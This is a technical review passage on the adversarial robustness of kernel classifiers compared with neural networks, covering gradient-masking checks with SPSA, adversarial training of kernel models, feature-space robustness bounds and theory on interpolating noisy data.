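Yadav and colleagues repeated their attacks with SPSA, which estimates gradients from scores alone, to check for gradient masking. If PGD's gradients were uninformative, SPSA might find adversarial inputs that PGD missed. SPSA was weaker than PGD against both exact kernels and networks. For example, Gaussian KLR on FashionMNIST at 8/255 kept 78.5% accuracy under SPSA and 72.3% under PGD. Yadav and colleagues concluded that these models do not mask their gradients.

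The first of the check's two limitations is that its gradient estimates were very rough. Each averaged 16 random directions, or 32 for KLR, which in 784 dimensions gives a typical overlap with the true gradient of 0.14 or 0.20. SPSA was therefore much weaker than PGD even where PGD worked well. On KMNIST at 40/255, Laplace KRR's accuracy was 61.4% under SPSA and 13.5% under PGD. A classifier could mask its gradients considerably and still be more accurate under SPSA than under PGD.

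The other limitation is that SPSA measures the same local slope that PGD uses. At nearly all budgets, it compared scores after moving each pixel by 0.001, while an attack at 40/255 can move a pixel by 0.157. These comparisons can reveal a software error in the gradient, or a score that oscillates over distances shorter than 0.001. If the score is flat near the input, or slopes towards the wrong region, as it does in the two-point Gaussian example, both SPSA and PGD will fail. With very narrow kernels, SPSA may do worse than PGD, because rounding can erase small differences between scores.

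The SPSA results for Gaussian KLR cover FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, where Gaussian KLR kept 73.4%. Two other attacks would test that figure better. The first is Han and Rubinstein's method, which lowers the ratio between the two highest scores. The second starts from training images of other classes, bisects towards the input to find the boundary, and then shortens the perturbation, so it doesn't need a useful gradient at the input.

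### Random features and a case of masking

SPSA did expose masking in one type of classifier, the random-feature classifier. Computing an exact kernel score requires a pass through the training points. A random-feature classifier avoids this by replacing the kernel with a fixed number of random features and training a linear classifier on them. For Gaussian and Laplace kernels, each feature can take the form cos(ω·x + c), where ω is a random vector of frequencies and c is a random shift. As Wu, Hu and Gu explain in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, this works because the products of the features of x and z, averaged over many features, approximate K(x, z).

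With 50,000 Laplace features on KMNIST, Yadav and colleagues measured the following accuracies.

| ε | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

SPSA reduced this classifier's accuracy to below the 10% expected from guessing. The classifier would seem about as robust as Gaussian KLR at 40/255 if it were tested only with PGD.

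Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the distribution of the frequencies. Laplace features use frequencies ω drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces extremely large values. Among 50,000 draws, the longest ω is typically tens of thousands of times as long as the median one. The slope of cos(ω·x + c) grows in proportion to ω, so a few features that oscillate very fast dominate the gradient, although they add no more to the score than the others. PGD follows these oscillations, which reverse long before a step is complete.

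SPSA limits the influence of high-frequency features. Along a random direction Δ, the slope of a feature is −(ω·Δ) sin(ω·x + c), which has no upper limit as the frequency ω grows. The finite difference with step t is −sin(ω·x + c) sin(tω·Δ)/t, which is at most 1/t in size. With t = 0.001, no feature can contribute more than 1,000 times its weight, so lower-frequency features can determine the direction of the gradient estimate. Gaussian features rarely have extreme frequencies, and tests with SPSA showed no masking for them.

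For Gaussian features, robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of features under both attacks. With 50,000 features on FashionMNIST, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 42.9%, compared with 26.9% for LeNet. For Laplace features, the square loss gave erratic results, but with the cross-entropy loss, robustness rose with the number of features even under SPSA.

These findings seem to contradict a theorem in Hassani and Javanmard's *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2024), which shows that too many random features reduce robustness. Yadav and colleagues say their results cast doubt on the theorem's practical value, and suggest that its assumption about evenly spread features makes it too pessimistic. But the settings also differ in other ways. The theorem concerns regression with adversarial training and lets the input dimension, number of features and number of training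 points grow together, while Yadav and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on images of a fixed size.

Their ten-class experiments also hardly test the effect of excess parameters. They used 10,000 to 60,000 features for datasets of 60,000 training images, so adding features mainly brought the classifier closer to the exact kernel. The experiments on pairs of classes are more relevant because 20,000 features exceed the roughly 12,000 training images for a pair in FashionMNIST. In those experiments, classifiers with Gaussian features were more robust at 20,000 features than at 5,000. This is evidence against a general rule that more features reduce robustness, but not against the theorem in the setting it covers.

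### An earlier study with the opposite finding

Wang (2021) reports in an MIT master's thesis, *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, that kernel classifiers and neural networks lack robustness in similar ways. According to Yadav and colleagues, Wang tested support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels and found that neither was robust.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The accuracy of Yadav and colleagues' Gaussian support vector machine fell from 89.6% to 8.3% on FashionMNIST at a budget of 20/255, and on KMNIST it did slightly worse than LeNet at nearly every budget. Their strongest evidence comes from Laplace kernels and the logistic loss, which the other study's experiments on linear and Gaussian support vector machines did not cover. They also say that a Gaussian kernel needs proper tuning to be robust. The claim that kernel classifiers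 in general are more robust than networks is therefore too broad. The evidence is good for Laplace kernels against ordinarily trained networks on FashionMNIST, where the gap is large even though PGD still makes the kernel classifier misclassify many images. It is weaker for Gaussian KLR, whose advantage may be due to failed attacks.

The theoretical part of Wang's thesis gives evidence that the most accurate classifier is usually not the most robust. This suggests aiming for robustness directly, by choosing a suitable family of models or by training against attacks.

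### Training a kernel classifier against attacks

Adversarial training of a linear classifier is hardly more difficult than ordinary training, because the worst-case loss has a formula. With a kernel classifier, each training step would have to find the most damaging perturbation of every training point, and gradient ascent may miss it by stopping at a lower local maximum.

The representer theorem also doesn't apply to the worst-case loss, because it covers losses that depend only on the scores at the n training points. The worst-case loss depends on the score at every input within ε of those points, so even the exact solution may not be a weighted sum of n kernel values.

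Yadav and colleagues avoid both problems by treating the score as linear near each training point. Within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the score at xᵢ can then change by at most ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁. Since the slope of the logistic loss is never more than 1, the loss rises by at most the same amount. For two classes, they minimise

Σ [ℓ(f(xᵢ)) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁] + (λ/2)‖f‖²,

where ℓ is the logistic loss for the label of xᵢ and ‖f‖ is the RKHS norm. This problem is convex. For a linear score, ∇f is w everywhere, and the added term becomes ordinary ℓ1 weight decay. It therefore doesn't fade for points that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin, as Goodfellow and colleagues' worst-case loss does.

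The solution has a finite form, but each training point needs d coefficients for the derivatives of the kernel in addition to the usual αᵢ. For two FashionMNIST classes, this means about 9.4 million coefficients instead of 12,000. With ten classes and all 60,000 images, there would be 471 million. Yadav and colleagues reduce this to 48 million by requiring the derivative coefficients of each point to be the product of one vector over pixels and one over classes, which makes the problem non-convex.

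During training, the program stores a perturbation for each training point. Each step moves the perturbations of a random batch along the score's gradient and clips them to ±ε, while also updating the classifier's coefficients to reduce the total loss. For ten classes, training took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary KLR and 12 minutes for adversarial training of LeNet. The method needs a twice-differentiable kernel, which rules out the Laplace kernel because it has a kink wherever x equals a training point.

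On KMNIST, adversarially trained Gaussian KLR had 88.4% clean accuracy and 82.4% accuracy under PGD at 20/255. Laplace KRR had higher clean accuracy, at 92.6%, but fell to 69.5% under the same attack. In the bisection tests, the adversarially trained kernel classifier had the largest estimated distances of all the models.

The penalty measures the gradient only at the training points, so training can reduce it by making the score flat there and steep in between. These tests may not detect this. In the two-point example with γ = 10, the gradient at each training point is about 0.0009, so the penalty is almost zero, yet the boundary is only 0.5 away. Training a narrow kernel with this penalty may therefore mask its gradients. The linear approximation is accurate for small budgets, but if pixels again range from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 allows a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.8 in 784 dimensions,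 close to the length scale of 2 that Yadav and colleagues used.

### Perturbing the features instead

If the attacker could perturb the feature vector Φ(x) directly, the worst case would again have a formula. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, derive it for the square loss. Let the attacker add any vector v of length at most r to Φ(x). Since the score is linear in the features, this changes it by at most r‖f‖, and the attacker reaches that limit by choosing v parallel to the weight vector in feature space. To do the most damage, the attacker moves the score away from the target y, so the worst-case loss is

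(|y − f(x)| + r‖f‖)².

Ordinary ridge regression adds its penalty outside the square. Here ‖f‖ is inside, so the penalty also grows with the error at each point.

Protection in feature space carries over to the input. An input perturbation δ moves the feature vector from Φ(x) to Φ(x + δ). If this distance is at most r, the feature-space attacker could have made the same move, so the input attack can't do more damage. For a Gaussian kernel, the condition holds for every δ whose ℓ2 length is at most

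√((1/γ) ln(2/(2 − r²))).

(The table in the paper prints r in place of r² in this formula. For r below 1, that overstates the protected distance. With γ = 1 and r = 0.1, it gives 0.23 instead of 0.07.)

Ribeiro and colleagues solve the training problem by repeated ridge regression, recomputing the ridge penalty and a weight for each of the n training points between rounds. This usually converges in a few rounds, each of which takes on the order of n³ operations unless an approximation speeds it up.

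In 2021, Wu and colleagues had used the same idea for support vector machines, relying on an earlier inequality by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor. The worst-case hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − y f(x) + r‖f‖).

In the printed version, the last term has a minus sign, which would make the attacker reduce the loss, and the sign carries over into the training rule. Each training step uses one random training point and one random feature so that the method can handle large datasets.

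Wu and colleagues call the link between input and feature perturbations tight, whereas Yadav and colleagues consider this kind of bound often too conservative. An example supports the second view. When d = 784, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.88. With γ = 0.125, the feature-space budget that covers them is r = 0.43. Suppose a KRR classifier fits 12,000 training images exactly, with labels of ±1 and all images so far apart that their kernel values are close to zero. Its RKHS norm is then about √12,000, or 110, so the bound on the change in score is 110 × 0.43, or about 47, although the scores are mostly between −1 and 1. Nearly all the feature vectors within the budget correspond to no image.

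Training against such an attacker forces ‖f‖ to be much smaller, which may mean a poor fit. Ribeiro and colleagues also study the method for improving accuracy on clean data, with a budget that shrinks as 1/√n. They prove that this budget can be set without knowing how noisy the data are, unlike the penalty in ridge regression. But for n = 12,000 and γ = 0.125, a budget of 1/√n protects only against input perturbations up to length 0.018, so a setting that suits clean data may offer almost no protection against attacks.

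### Fitting noisy data exactly

Limiting the RKHS norm matters most when the training data contain noise. In the regression task that Hou and colleagues studied with the neural tangent kernel, a function trained until it passes through every noisy value has a worst-case squared error, within a distance r of an input, of at least the order of

log(n rᵈ),

provided that n rᵈ, which is roughly the number of training points within r, grows without limit.

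An attacker who can reach many training points can move the input to the one with the largest noise, where the function reproduces that noise exactly. With normally distributed noise, the largest of 100 values is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. The squared error therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of points within reach.

Hou and colleagues consider a kernel that adds a very narrow spike to the neural tangent kernel. The fitted function passes through every noisy value, but the spikes narrow so quickly with more data that its average error tends to zero. An attacker can still move an input onto a spike, and the worst-case error diverges as before.

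Early stopping prevents this by keeping ‖f‖ bounded. Stopping at time t limits the norm much as a ridge penalty of about 1/t would. In five dimensions, if the true function is as smooth as those the kernel generates, the best stopping time grows as n^0.55, while the theorem guarantees divergence only after a time of order n^2.2. For n = 400, ignoring constants, these times are 26 and about 530,000.

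In experiments with the exact kernel, the worst-case error first fell and then rose as training went on, as expected. This happened on artificial data in one and five dimensions and on a medical dataset with ten variables. The rise was steep in one dimension, but in higher dimensions the error levelled off. Hou and colleagues also tried to repair overfitted functions by averaging their predictions over randomly perturbed inputs after discarding extreme values. This worked in one dimension but did poorly on the other data.

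The theorem is of little use for images. With n = 60,000 and d = 784, n rᵈ exceeds 1 only if r is above 0.98, and even a ball of that radius has too little volume to contain another training image if the images were spread evenly. Yadav and colleagues suggest that KRR can fit its training data almost exactly and still be robust. This is compatible with the theorem if the labels are mostly correct and wrongly labelled images are out of the attacker's reach. If a wrongly labelled training image is within the attacker's budget, the attacker can move the input to that image, where a classifier that fits the data exactly is certain to be wrong.
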